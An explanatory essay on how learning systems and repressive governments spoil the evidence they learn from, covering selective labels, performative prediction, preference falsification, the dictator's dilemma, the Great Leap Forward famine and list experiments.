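# Learning systems that corrupt their own feedback by acting on the world

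## How can a decision-maker spoil the evidence it learns from?

A learning system is in a feedback loop when its decisions help produce the records it later learns from. Banks, employers, police forces and video platforms all run such systems, which predict something about people, act on the prediction, and use the outcome to improve later predictions. But the action may have changed the outcome or prevented anyone from observing it. Governments can have the same problem without computers, because a ruler who punishes critics hears less criticism and may wrongly conclude that people are content.

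### The loop in four steps

Lending makes a convenient example.

1. A lender fits a model to records of past loans. Each record pairs what the lender knew about a borrower, such as a credit score, with a *label*, the recorded outcome from which the model learns. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid.
2. A *policy* turns the model's predictions into action. The word covers any rule by which a system or a government gets from belief to action. A lender's policy is often a simple threshold: lend if the predicted chance of repayment is above 80%, say, and otherwise refuse.
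3. The action affects what the next records contain.
4. The lender adds the new records to the old ones, fits the model again and puts the new version to work. This is *retraining*, and from here the process returns to the second step.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence using dynamical systems theory, the applied mathematics of processes that change over time and affect one another. A decision closes the loop when it affects an earlier part of the sequence. If every applicant's label reached the records whatever the lender decided, and the decision had no effect on anyone's finances or conduct, the loop would be open and retraining would be the ordinary accumulation of evidence. A rain forecaster's loop is open because the forecast doesn't affect how much rain the gauge collects.

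Retraining is the usual way of coping with a changing world, but it also creates a loop between model and data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) claims that real-world learning systems cannot avoid this loop. The loop need not do harm, and whether it does depends on how the system's actions enter the records it learns from. Engineers often want a closed loop, and Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can reduce a model's biases as well as perpetuate or reinforce them.

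### Hidden outcomes and changed behaviour

One way is by hiding outcomes, which a decision-maker can do even without changing the people it decides about. When a lender refuses an applicant, he never takes out the loan, so the lender never learns whether he would have repaid it. Similarly, an employer learns about the skills of only the people it hired. Labels that exist only for the cases that earlier decisions allowed to play out are called *selective labels*. They make it hard to judge a new policy because, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

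The lender's model is more likely to stay too harsh than too generous. If it is too generous to restaurant owners, some of them default, the defaults enter the records, and retraining corrects the model. If it is too harsh, the lender refuses restaurant owners and gets no records of whether they would have repaid, so the mistake can persist however often the model is retrained.

An action can also change what people do. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam on the main road at five o'clock. Drivers hear the forecast and go another way, and at five the main road is clear. The sensors counted every car, so no outcome is missing, but the count is a poor estimate of how many drivers would have come without the warning, which is what the service wanted to predict. If an engineer refits the model to that afternoon's traffic, it will forecast a clear road next time, and the drivers will come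 back. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the opposite case, in which drivers fill a route because the service expects it to be quiet. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the behaviour or outcomes it predicts. Such a prediction can also make itself come true, as when a platform expects a visitor to like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it.

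Lending involves both effects. A lender may refuse a risky applicant, which hides whether the applicant would have repaid, or may charge a higher interest rate, which Pagan and colleagues note makes default more likely. Borrowers also respond to the lender's model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions customers who alter their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

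Sometimes people respond to a system by no longer using it, which removes them from its later data. Pagan and colleagues describe non-native speakers who stop using a voice assistant because it works poorly for them. The developer's later recordings then come from native speakers, and retraining may skew the model further towards them. The company will find this hard to detect because the users who could have revealed the fault have left.

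### A governor who counts complaints

Political complaints can fail as evidence in the same way. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 residents, 400 of whom have a grievance against the governor. Half of those 400 complain, so his office receives 200 complaints. The governor knows from experience that about half of aggrieved residents speak up, so he doubles the count and correctly estimates that 400 have a grievance.

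Then the governor's police arrest some of the people who complained, and after that only one in ten aggrieved residents dares to complain. The office receives 40 complaints. The governor still assumes that half complain, so he doubles the count and infers that there are 80 aggrieved residents.

Arrests also anger more people. If they raise the number of aggrieved people from 400 to 500, the office receives 50 complaints and the governor infers that 100 people are aggrieved.

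| | Aggrieved residents | Share who complain | Complaints | Governor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arrests | 400 | one half | 200 | 400 |
| After, grievance unchanged | 400 | one tenth | 40 | 80 |
| After, grievance increased | 500 | one tenth | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, real grievance has risen by a quarter, while the governor's estimate has fallen from 400 to 100. His figures make the arrests look successful, and if he trusts those figures, he will order more arrests.

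All four steps of the loop are present, though the "model" is nothing more than a habit of doubling. The arrests changed behaviour, and the change in behaviour hid the grievances. (Some of the silent may go further and praise the governor in public, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification.)

The number of complaints is the number of aggrieved residents multiplied by the share who complain, and the governor sees only the product. Fifty complaints could come from a town with 100 aggrieved residents if half complain, 250 if one in five do, or 500 if one in ten do, and the governor can't tell from the complaints which is true. His estimate is off by the ratio of the true share to the share he assumes. After the arrests, one in ten complain but he assumes half do, so his estimate is always one fifth of the true number.

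He could still tell whether grievance was rising or falling as long as the share stayed constant. At one in ten, a rise in grievance from 400 to 500 would raise complaints from 40 to 50, and he would be right to conclude that things were getting worse. But each new round of arrests is likely to change the share.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Waiting for more complaints before drawing conclusions would not solve the governor's problem, because it would only reduce *sampling error*, the chance variation in who turns up in a limited count. The example does contain some sampling error. If each of the 500 aggrieved residents decides independently and has a one-in-ten chance of complaining, the count will typically land within about 7 of 50, and the estimate within about 13 of 100.

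Suppose the town were instead a province a hundred times as large, with 50,000 aggrieved people. The governor receives about 5,000 complaints, give or take 67, and infers that 10,000 people are aggrieved, give or take 134. He has more reason to be confident because the scatter has shrunk from 13% of the estimate to little more than 1%, but the estimate is still one fifth of the true number.

Statisticians call the part of the error that does not shrink *bias*. *Missing data as data*, which deals with crowdsourced and self-reported data, puts a price on it by asking how large a simple random sample would have to be to give an equally accurate average. That number is the *effective sample size*, and it is approximately

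f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

where f is the fraction of the population that appears in the data and ρ is the correlation between appearing there and the quantity under study. The size of the population drops out. If the data cover 1% of a country and ρ is a mere 0.05, the formula gives about 4. A hundred thousand volunteers from a country of ten million would then be worth four people picked at random.

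Real surveys show the effect too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among Indian adults with the figures on India's vaccination portal from May to September 2021. Both surveys overstated uptake. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents but was not a random sample. Its error averaged 37% even after weighting. The smaller, a designed survey with a median of 2,700 respondents, had an average error of 14%.

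Nobody had frightened unvaccinated people out of the larger survey, so the comparison supports only the general point that a larger sample does not remove selection bias. A surveyor with a biased sample can often find the source of the bias, measure it once against a better benchmark, and correct for it. The governor creates his own bias and may add to it whenever he acts on his estimate, so a correction based on last year's complaints may not fit this year's.

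### Early accounts of self-fulfilling and self-defeating prediction

Social scientists recognized that a prediction can change what it predicts long before anyone trained a model on the results. Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument, a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes him as saying that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, where each man guesses at the other's guesses with no obvious place to stop.

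Twenty years later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the picture true. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prophecy fails.

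Merton argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates error because the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof that he was right all along. His main case was the American trade unionist who favoured keeping Black workers out of the union because they broke strikes. Exclusion from unions and from many jobs had left those workers with little other employment, so the unionist was observing facts that he and other unionists had helped produce. Where unions later admitted Black workers, Merton reported, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. He gave no figures, but checking whether the strikebreaking continues after the policy changes is the right kind of test.

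King and Mertens, writing on the ethics of prediction, say that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", which applies to a machine as well as a unionist. The governor gets no error signal either, though for a different reason. Merton's bank really did fail, as predicted, but grievance in the town never fell to the level that the governor inferred, and only the complaint file supports his inference.

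A public forecast can allow for people's reaction to it and still be correct, as Grunberg and Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon showed the same year in a paper on election forecasts. These results refuted the strong form of Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail. Suppose the traffic service announces that a share ŷ of drivers will take the main road, and R(ŷ) is the share who take it after hearing the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. As an invented example, let R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, so that a forecast of heavier traffic keeps more drivers away. If the service announces 80%, only 32% take the road, but if it announces 50%, exactly 50% do.

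Such a forecast exists whenever the response has no sudden jumps and both shares run from 0 to 1. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the response is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must at some point touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster has to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and may never find the correct forecast even if one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of markets under uncertainty and concluded that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

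In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that learning algorithms can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause, even when a small change in the prediction makes the outcomes jump, provided the predictor can randomise. But he also proves that such predictions may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose a school tells every pupil that he has an even chance of passing. Pupils who hear this pass half the time, while pupils who hear that they will pass always do. The even-chance forecast matches the school's records but doesn't distinguish between pupils. If the school had instead told every pupil that he would pass, the forecast would have been right every time.

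## What does a government stop learning when it silences dissent?

When arrests frightened residents out of complaining, the governor lost both an accurate count and the details in the complaints, such as a dry well or a tax collector who takes bribes, which he could have used to decide what to repair. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman made this kind of information central to his theory of how organisations decline and recover.

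Hirschman asked how managers find out that their organisation is failing. Its customers, members or citizens can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and protest in the hope of changing it, which he called *voice*. Both are signs of decline, but voice carries more detail. If a railway loses a fifth of its freight, its managers know something is wrong, but late trains, theft and high prices could each have caused the loss. A furious letter from a shipper whose cargo rotted in a siding points to late trains.

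Hirschman came to the idea through Nigeria's railways, which competed poorly with lorries. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses with most reason to complain had quickly moved their cargo to the roads. The government owned and subsidised the railway, so its managers did not much mind losing the business. Exit had removed the customers who would have used their voice, much as the departure of badly served users left the voice assistant's developer without the recordings that would have exposed the fault.

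States can lose their critics in the same way. Well over two million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay that for most of the country's history emigration had weakened opposition at home. The Wall stopped most people from leaving, while the police went on punishing dissent. According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, Hirschman had assumed that governments and firms would heed agitating citizens. Arresting people who complain is worse than ignoring them, because it also teaches their neighbours to keep quiet.

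### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe looked at the same silence from the ruler's side in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler who forces people to cheer can't use the cheering to find out whether they like him. Wintrobe (2001) defines this "Dictator's Dilemma" as the insecurity that every dictator feels about how much support he really has. The 1998 book's chapter on the dilemma uses the example of the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. He often entered musical contests, but nobody could learn much about his playing from the applause.

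Because of that insecurity, Wintrobe argues, a dictator cannot stay in power through repression alone and must also buy loyalty. A review of the book for the Independent Institute notes that this is difficult because repression leads most opponents to pose as supporters. The ruler may therefore be paying people who would desert him in a crisis.

Repression doesn't necessarily make a ruler less safe overall. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) uses a formal model to examine the question and points out that when a regime is repressive enough, the opposition can't tell how popular the ruler is either. His opponents may stay at home when they could have won. The ruler, meanwhile, must decide whether to call out the security forces without knowing if the threat is real, so neither option is attractive.

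Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler would lose 100 if he were overthrown, and that mobilising the security forces costs 10 and always stops a revolt. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that a revolt is coming, doing nothing loses him 5 on average, which is less than 10, so he does nothing and risks being overthrown. If he thinks the chance is 20%, he mobilises, but four times out of five there is no revolt. If he could see a revolt coming, he would spend 10 only when there was one, which averages 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. The information he lacks is therefore worth 4.5 or 8, respectively.

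Rulers often give up information knowingly. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators censor the news even though they need information to govern and survive. In a later survey of research on nondemocratic politics, Sonin (2026) treats this as a sacrifice that rulers make to stay in power: they restrict the media even though this makes their own bureaucracies somewhat less efficient, and they give loyalists jobs that call for competence. A badly informed ruler may therefore have judged, perhaps correctly, that a free press was more dangerous to him than a lack of information.

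### Private and public preferences

In Wintrobe's account, the ruler doesn't know what his subjects think. Timur Kuran added that they don't know what one another think either, and that this can keep an unpopular government in place for decades and then bring it down in weeks.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's *private preference*, how he would vote in a secret ballot, from his *public preference*, the position he takes in front of others. Preference falsification is the gap between them. Kuran puts political positions on a line from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. A person with private preference x weighs reputation and integrity when he decides which side to support in public. Reputation means the rewards and punishments that come from being known as a supporter of a side, which improve as that side grows. Integrity means the discomfort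 of saying what he does not believe. He ignores his own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

If S is the share of people he expects to support the opposition, he joins it when

F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the reputational benefits of siding with the opposition and the government, and N measures integrity, which is greater the closer his public position is to his private one. Kuran leaves the exact functions open. With the simple choices F(S) = 1 + S, f(1 − S) = 1 + (1 − S) and N(x) = x, the condition reduces to S ≥ 1 − x. Someone who is strongly against the government, at x = 0.8, then joins once 20% of the population has done so. Someone who mildly prefers the government, at x = 0.4, holds out until 60%.

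That tipping level is the person's *threshold*. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) introduced the concept to explain riots. He observed that joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Kuran's version ties the threshold to concealed opinion, so it allows for people who cheer a government they hate.

The inequality can also account for repression. Suppose the government punishes open opponents, which reduces the benefit of joining them by 0.4. The condition becomes S ≥ 1.2 − x, so everyone's threshold rises by 20 percentage points. Even a person with x = 1, who detests the government, now waits for a fifth of the population to go first. Fewer people protest, even though no one has changed their mind about the government.

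A person who reaches his threshold changes his public position abruptly. Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applied the theory to many subjects besides revolution, and Rasmusen's (1998) review of the book gives the example of someone whose own ideal is 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. He might declare for 0 while average public opinion is at 59, then switch when it reaches 60. Anyone who watched only his public statements would have thought him a loyalist until the day he changed sides.

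### A society of ten people

Kuran worked through a small example in his 1991 article *Now out of Never*. Ten people have thresholds, in per cent, of

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The first of the ten people opposes the government whatever anyone else does, and the tenth won't oppose it while anyone else still supports it. At the start, only the first person publicly opposes it, so public opposition is 10%. Everyone else needs to see more than 10% opposition before joining, so nobody moves, and the society could stay like this indefinitely.

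Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. Public opposition is already at 10%, so she joins, which raises it to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30% and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in opposition.

Kuran then raises the third person's threshold from 20 to 30. The second person still joins after her bad day at the ministry, and opposition still reaches 20%, but it stops there because nobody else has a threshold that low.

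| Thresholds of the ten people | Where public opposition settles |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 20, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

A ruler looking at the first and third societies would see one dissident and nine supporters in each, even though a single bad day could bring revolution in one of them.

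We can also use the simplified inequality to work out what these people privately think. With thresholds equal to 1 − x, the first five lean towards the opposition, the sixth is undecided, and the last four prefer the government. Private opinion is close to evenly split throughout. Public opposition starts at 10%, which understates private opposition, and rises to 90%, which overstates it. By then, the seventh, eighth and ninth people have joined a movement they privately dislike. The new government would overestimate its support as much as the old one did.

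Kuran thinks revolutionary leaders partly understand this. In his account, they remember how quickly the last government lost support, fear that a counter-revolution would spread just as fast, and start repressing people almost at once, including some who risked their lives for the revolution. This repression leaves the new rulers facing the dictator's dilemma too.

### Why nobody foresaw 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within a few months in 1989, and few people expected it. After the Berlin Wall came down, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. According to Kuran, 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

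Rulers did not foresee the collapse either. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Soviet Politburo was busy with a panicky report about the Baltic republics and did not discuss Germany at all. Leading dissidents were also surprised by their victory. *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a blog post, reprints the speech that the Czech playwright Václav Havel made to the US Congress in February 1990. He recalled that when the police arrested him the previous October, he did not know whether it was for two days or two years, but he was president by the end of December.

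The rulers were ignorant of what people thought because people had every reason to lie to them. Dissidents were ignorant too, even though people had less reason to deceive them. A dissident could talk candidly with only a few friends, so he judged everyone else by what they did in public, as the rulers did. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, and made governments they despised look invincible. Each person who hung out a flag on a state holiday gave his neighbours a little more evidence that they were alone in their opposition.

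Even a ruler with informers everywhere might learn who complained at home and still not know how many protesters each of those people would need to see before joining in. The people complaining might not know either. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that explosions of dissent are surprising because nobody knows what would trigger people to speak honestly.

Once protest begins, it supplies the missing information. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes the version of cascade theory that Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied to the protests of 1989. In this version, the boldest people protest first, which shows others how widespread the discontent is or how the state will react. Others then join and reveal more. By common estimates, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and after the securityforces did not shoot, about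 300,000 marched two weeks later.

Kuran had found the same surprise in earlier revolutions. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in January 1917, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. The revolution began the next month. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah could be toppled. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

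These cases show that revolutions can surprise well-informed people with everything to lose. They are weaker evidence for Kuran's explanation, because he chose them for being surprising and because the surprise could have had other causes. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East European governments, so opposition became much safer for everybody at about the same time. Kuran can describe that as a general fall in thresholds, and he does give Soviet reform a large role. But nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, and a theorist can find a set to fit almost any outcome afterwards.

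Romania fits less neatly. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes a popular uprising that began in Timișoara and a group of lesser party officials, retired generals and secret policemen who had been plotting for some time and took advantage of it. Soldiers helped repress the crowds half-heartedly until they realised that the regime was finished. Kuran's mathematics does allow for such people, because it weights each person's public preference by that person's influence, and a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. A few officers who change sides can matter as much as a very large crowd, so a ruler can be badly wrong about his own security even if he is right about the public.

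*An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution* (Makowsky and Rubin, 2013) provides a more general test by simulating a population of individuals who follow simple rules. In the simulation, people falsified their preferences more where authority was more centralised, and when some began to reveal their preferences, more people followed. Technology that connected people to a wider circle reduced falsification but made the cascades in centralised societies larger. An empirical comparison was consistent with these results. The simulation confirms that Kuran's mechanism would produce long quiet periods and sudden collapses, but it is harder to establish whether it produced the ones in Kuran's history.

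### Officials who pass on only good news

So far, the ruler has received everything people were willing to say. In practice, most of it reaches him through officials, who may withhold complaints to protect their careers. If one in ten of the governor's 500 aggrieved residents writes to complain and his clerks discard half of the 50 letters, he sees only 25. Assuming that half of aggrieved residents complain, he infers that there are 50 of them, instead of the 100 he would have inferred from all the letters.

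In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen used internal communications from a Chinese agency that monitored online complaints to compare what citizens had posted publicly with what the agency reported to the officials above it. The agency systematically concealed complaints of corruption that implicated lower-tier officials or people tied to those officials by patronage. It mostly did so by leaving the wrongdoing out of its reports, and seldom by deleting posts or inventing facts.

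The citizens in this study complained publicly on the internet, and their government had a strong interest in catching corrupt subordinates, but the information was still lost on its way up the hierarchy. The study covers one agency's reports, so it can't show how common the practice is across China. But it does show that allowing complaints is not enough if the people complained about help report those complaints to their superiors.

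The worst known case is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. The year before, the government had punished hundreds of thousands of critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government at first announced that China had grown 375 million tonnes of grain in 1958. It later cut the figure to 250 million, and eventually published a figure of 200 million.

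The state took its share of the grain based on such reports. It claimed a harvest of 270 million tonnes for 1959, but the later figure is 170 million. That year it bought about 67 million tonnes, some of which it then resold to the countryside. Its purchases were about a quarter of the claimed harvest, but nearly two fifths of the actual one. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many scholars give a figure near 30 million.

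The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that a free press helps prevent famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he writes that as the Chinese famine approached its peak, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. That figure matches the gap for 1959 between the claimed harvest and the later estimate. The gap for 1958 was 175 million tonnes until the government's own revision reduced it to 50 million. Sen blames the lack of a free press, which left the government deceived by its own propaganda and by local officials competing for credit in Beijing.

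Sen also argues that a government facing elections and a hostile press has a reason to act on bad news, and that Mao's government had no such reason. Events in 1959 suggest that both ignorance and this lack of incentive mattered. The leadership was seriously misinformed, but that summer one of its most senior members, the defence minister Peng Dehuai, told Mao in a private letter that the campaign was going badly. Mao dismissed him for it and began a new purge of "rightists", after which officials had even less reason to report a poor harvest. China also exported about four million tonnes of grain that year.

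The system had another defect besides false reporting. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that the famine was deadlier in places that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple shortage. They trace this to a procurement system in which the government set grain quotas in advance and could not adjust them when the harvest fell short. Even honest local reports would have saved few people if they arrived after the government had taken the grain.

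### Asking people without making them answer

If people hide their opinions, an ordinary poll will not reveal them. Survey researchers can get around this with a *list experiment*, which lets people answer a dangerous question without anyone learning how each of them answered.

The researcher divides respondents into two groups at random. Respondents in the first group see a list of, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Those in the second see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government", and also report only a number. Someone who answers "two" has not told the interviewer which two. But because chance decided who saw which list, the groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average, so the share who support the government is approximately

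average count in the second group − average count in the first group.

If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.6, about 70% of people support the government. If 90% say they support it when asked directly, the 20-point difference is an estimate of how many are pretending.

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four list experiments in a web survey in China, using standard questions about support for the regime. On all four questions, the share expressing support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found a similar gap in two experiments. More than 90% of their respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, as in most earlier polls, but estimated support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. Carter, Carter and Schick also estimate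 that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

On these figures, the party has considerably less support than ordinary polls indicate, but more than half the population may still support it. Although people can feign support, as Kuran argues, many in a cheering crowd may be sincere.

List experiments in Russia in early 2015 gave a different result. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter (2017) ran them within a year of the annexation of Crimea, when polls showed Vladimir Putin's approval at well over 80%. They gave respondents a list of politicians and asked how many they supported. This indirect method put Putin's support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the direct question, and Frye and his colleagues concluded that his popularity was largely real. Insincerity therefore does not simply rise with repression,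 and an autocrat can be popular.

That finding may not have lasted. When the same four political scientists repeated the exercise some years later, their estimates of Putin's support were further below his poll ratings. They presented the results as a cautionary note about the method because they could not be sure that concealment explained the gap.

List experiments are noisy. If counts vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 members, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. If the same 1,000 people are asked directly and 90% say yes, the margin is about 2 points. A single list experiment can therefore easily miss a ten-point gap caused by lying, or show one when nobody lied. The gaps of around 25 points in China are harder to attribute to chance, especially since they recur across questions.

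Respondents may also miscount. If one person in ten overlooks an item because the list is longer, the estimate of support drops by ten points even though everybody is honest, and the researcher will mistake carelessness for fear. In 2015, Frye and his colleagues checked for this with placebo lists, whose extra item nobody had reason to lie about, and found signs of a small undercount. Putin's true support may therefore have been slightly higher than they estimated.

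Fear can also inflate the list's estimate of support for the government. If a respondent agrees with nothing on the longer list, answering "zero" would reveal that he does not support the government, so if he is nervous he will say "one". Carter, Carter and Schick therefore treat their estimate of 50% to 70% as an upper limit. People who refuse to take part in a survey are missing from both the direct question and the list.

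A list experiment is safe to answer because it produces only a difference between group averages, but for the same reason it also can't identify which respondents are pretending. And it can't show whether a sincere supporter would still support the government if he had read a free press, because someone persuaded by propaganda gives the same answer as someone who made up his own mind.

Even a perfect list experiment would not measure what matters most to a ruler worried about revolution, which is people's thresholds for joining a protest. In Kuran's society of ten, with the simplified inequality, five people privately favour the opposition whether the third person's threshold is 20 or 30. An accurate survey would find 50% support for the opposition in both cases, before and after the second person's encounter at the ministry. But after the encounter, nine people would be protesting if the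 third person's threshold were 20, and two if it were 30.

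## What can be learned about the cases a system turned away?

A rejected loan applicant has no repayment record, and even he may not know whether he would have repaid. His case differs from that of a frightened citizen who hides an opinion, because the opinion exists and a careful survey can sometimes reveal it. To judge whether it was right to refuse the applicant, the lender has to infer from the people it accepted whether he would have repaid.

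Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give this problem a compact notation. Let X be what the lender knows about an applicant, such as his income and credit score, and let Y\* be 1 if he would repay a loan and 0 if he would default. Let Z be 1 if the records contain his outcome and 0 if they don't. An analyst sees X and Z for every applicant, but instead of Y\* sees only

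Y = Z × Y\*

When Z is 1, Y is the true outcome. When Z is 0, Y is 0 regardless of what the applicant would have done, so it carries no information about the applicant. In lending, Z is 1 when the lender approves the loan. In bail hearings, Z is 1 when the judge releases the defendant, because only a released defendant can fail to return to court.

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias". Doctors usually order a definitive test only for patients they suspect are ill. A researcher who evaluates a cheaper test only on those patients can badly misjudge how it would perform on everyone else.

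### Why good results on accepted cases can mislead

Engineers normally test a model by hiding the outcomes in some records from it, then comparing its predictions with those outcomes. Under selective labels, those records contain outcomes only for accepted people, so the test can't reveal errors about people the system turned away.

The errors can be large if the decision-maker saw something missing from the records. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who notice gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young defendants look identical on paper. Twenty have a tattoo, and 15 of those would miss their court date if released. Of the 80 without one, 8 would. The judge jails the 20 and releases the 80.

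A model trained on the released defendants will estimate that this kind of defendant has a 10% risk of missing court. When engineers test it on other released defendants, they will find that 10% missed court, however many they test, and wrongly conclude that the model is accurate. If the court follows the model and releases all 100, 23 will miss their court dates.

A model's accuracy on released defendants also doesn't show whether it would improve on the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a very accurate model could not help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak model could help if judges released people at random.

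### A lender that gives up too soon

Selective labels can do harm even if the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. Suppose a lender earns 40 when a borrower repays and loses 60 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 60%. It is considering a group of applicants it has never served. Unknown to the lender, 70% of them would repay, for an average profit of 10 per loan. The lender makes five trial loans and stops lending to the group if fewer than three borrowers repay.

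The chance of stopping is the chance of getting no, one or two repayments from five borrowers who each repay with probability 0.7:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.002 + 0.028 + 0.132 ≈ 16%

About one time in six, then, the lender turns away a profitable group. The group's recorded repayment rate is 40% or less, and it never changes because the lender makes no more loans to the group. The loss does not appear in the lender's accounts either, because it is profit the lender never made.

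If only 50% of a group would repay, there is an even chance that at least three of the first five borrowers repay and the lender wrongly keeps lending. But each further loan adds to the lender's records. By the hundredth loan, there is less than a 3% chance that 60 or more borrowers have repaid, so the lender will almost certainly have noticed its mistake.

Checking more often doesn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose the lender checks the repayment rate after every loan from the fifth onwards and stops lending to a group as soon as its rate drops below 60%. It will certainly stop lending to the bad group eventually, but it will also stop lending to the good group about half the time, because one unlucky stretch ends the lending permanently.

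A cleverer lender would count what it might learn from another loan as part of the loan's value. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) that even this does not guarantee the right answer. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates the gambler doesn't know, and each pull teaches him only about the lever he pulled. In Rothschild's model, the gambler is a shop choosing between two prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. The shop values later profit less than present profit. Rothschild proved that even if it balances present profit against the value of learning in the best possible way, it may settle permanently on the worse price, which economists call *incomplete learning*.

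For example, suppose the lender starts out thinking that the group is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 70% or 50%. After two repayments in five loans, it should put the chance that the rate is 70% at about 30%, which makes the expected repayment rate 56%. The next loan would lose about 4 on average. That loan might begin to show that the group is worth 10 per loan, but if the lender cares little about distant profits, or expects few such applicants, the information isn't worth the expected loss. Given what it knows, the lender is right to stop lending to the group. Only a lender that cared about its average profit over an unlimited future, with no discount for delay, would have reason never to stop completely.

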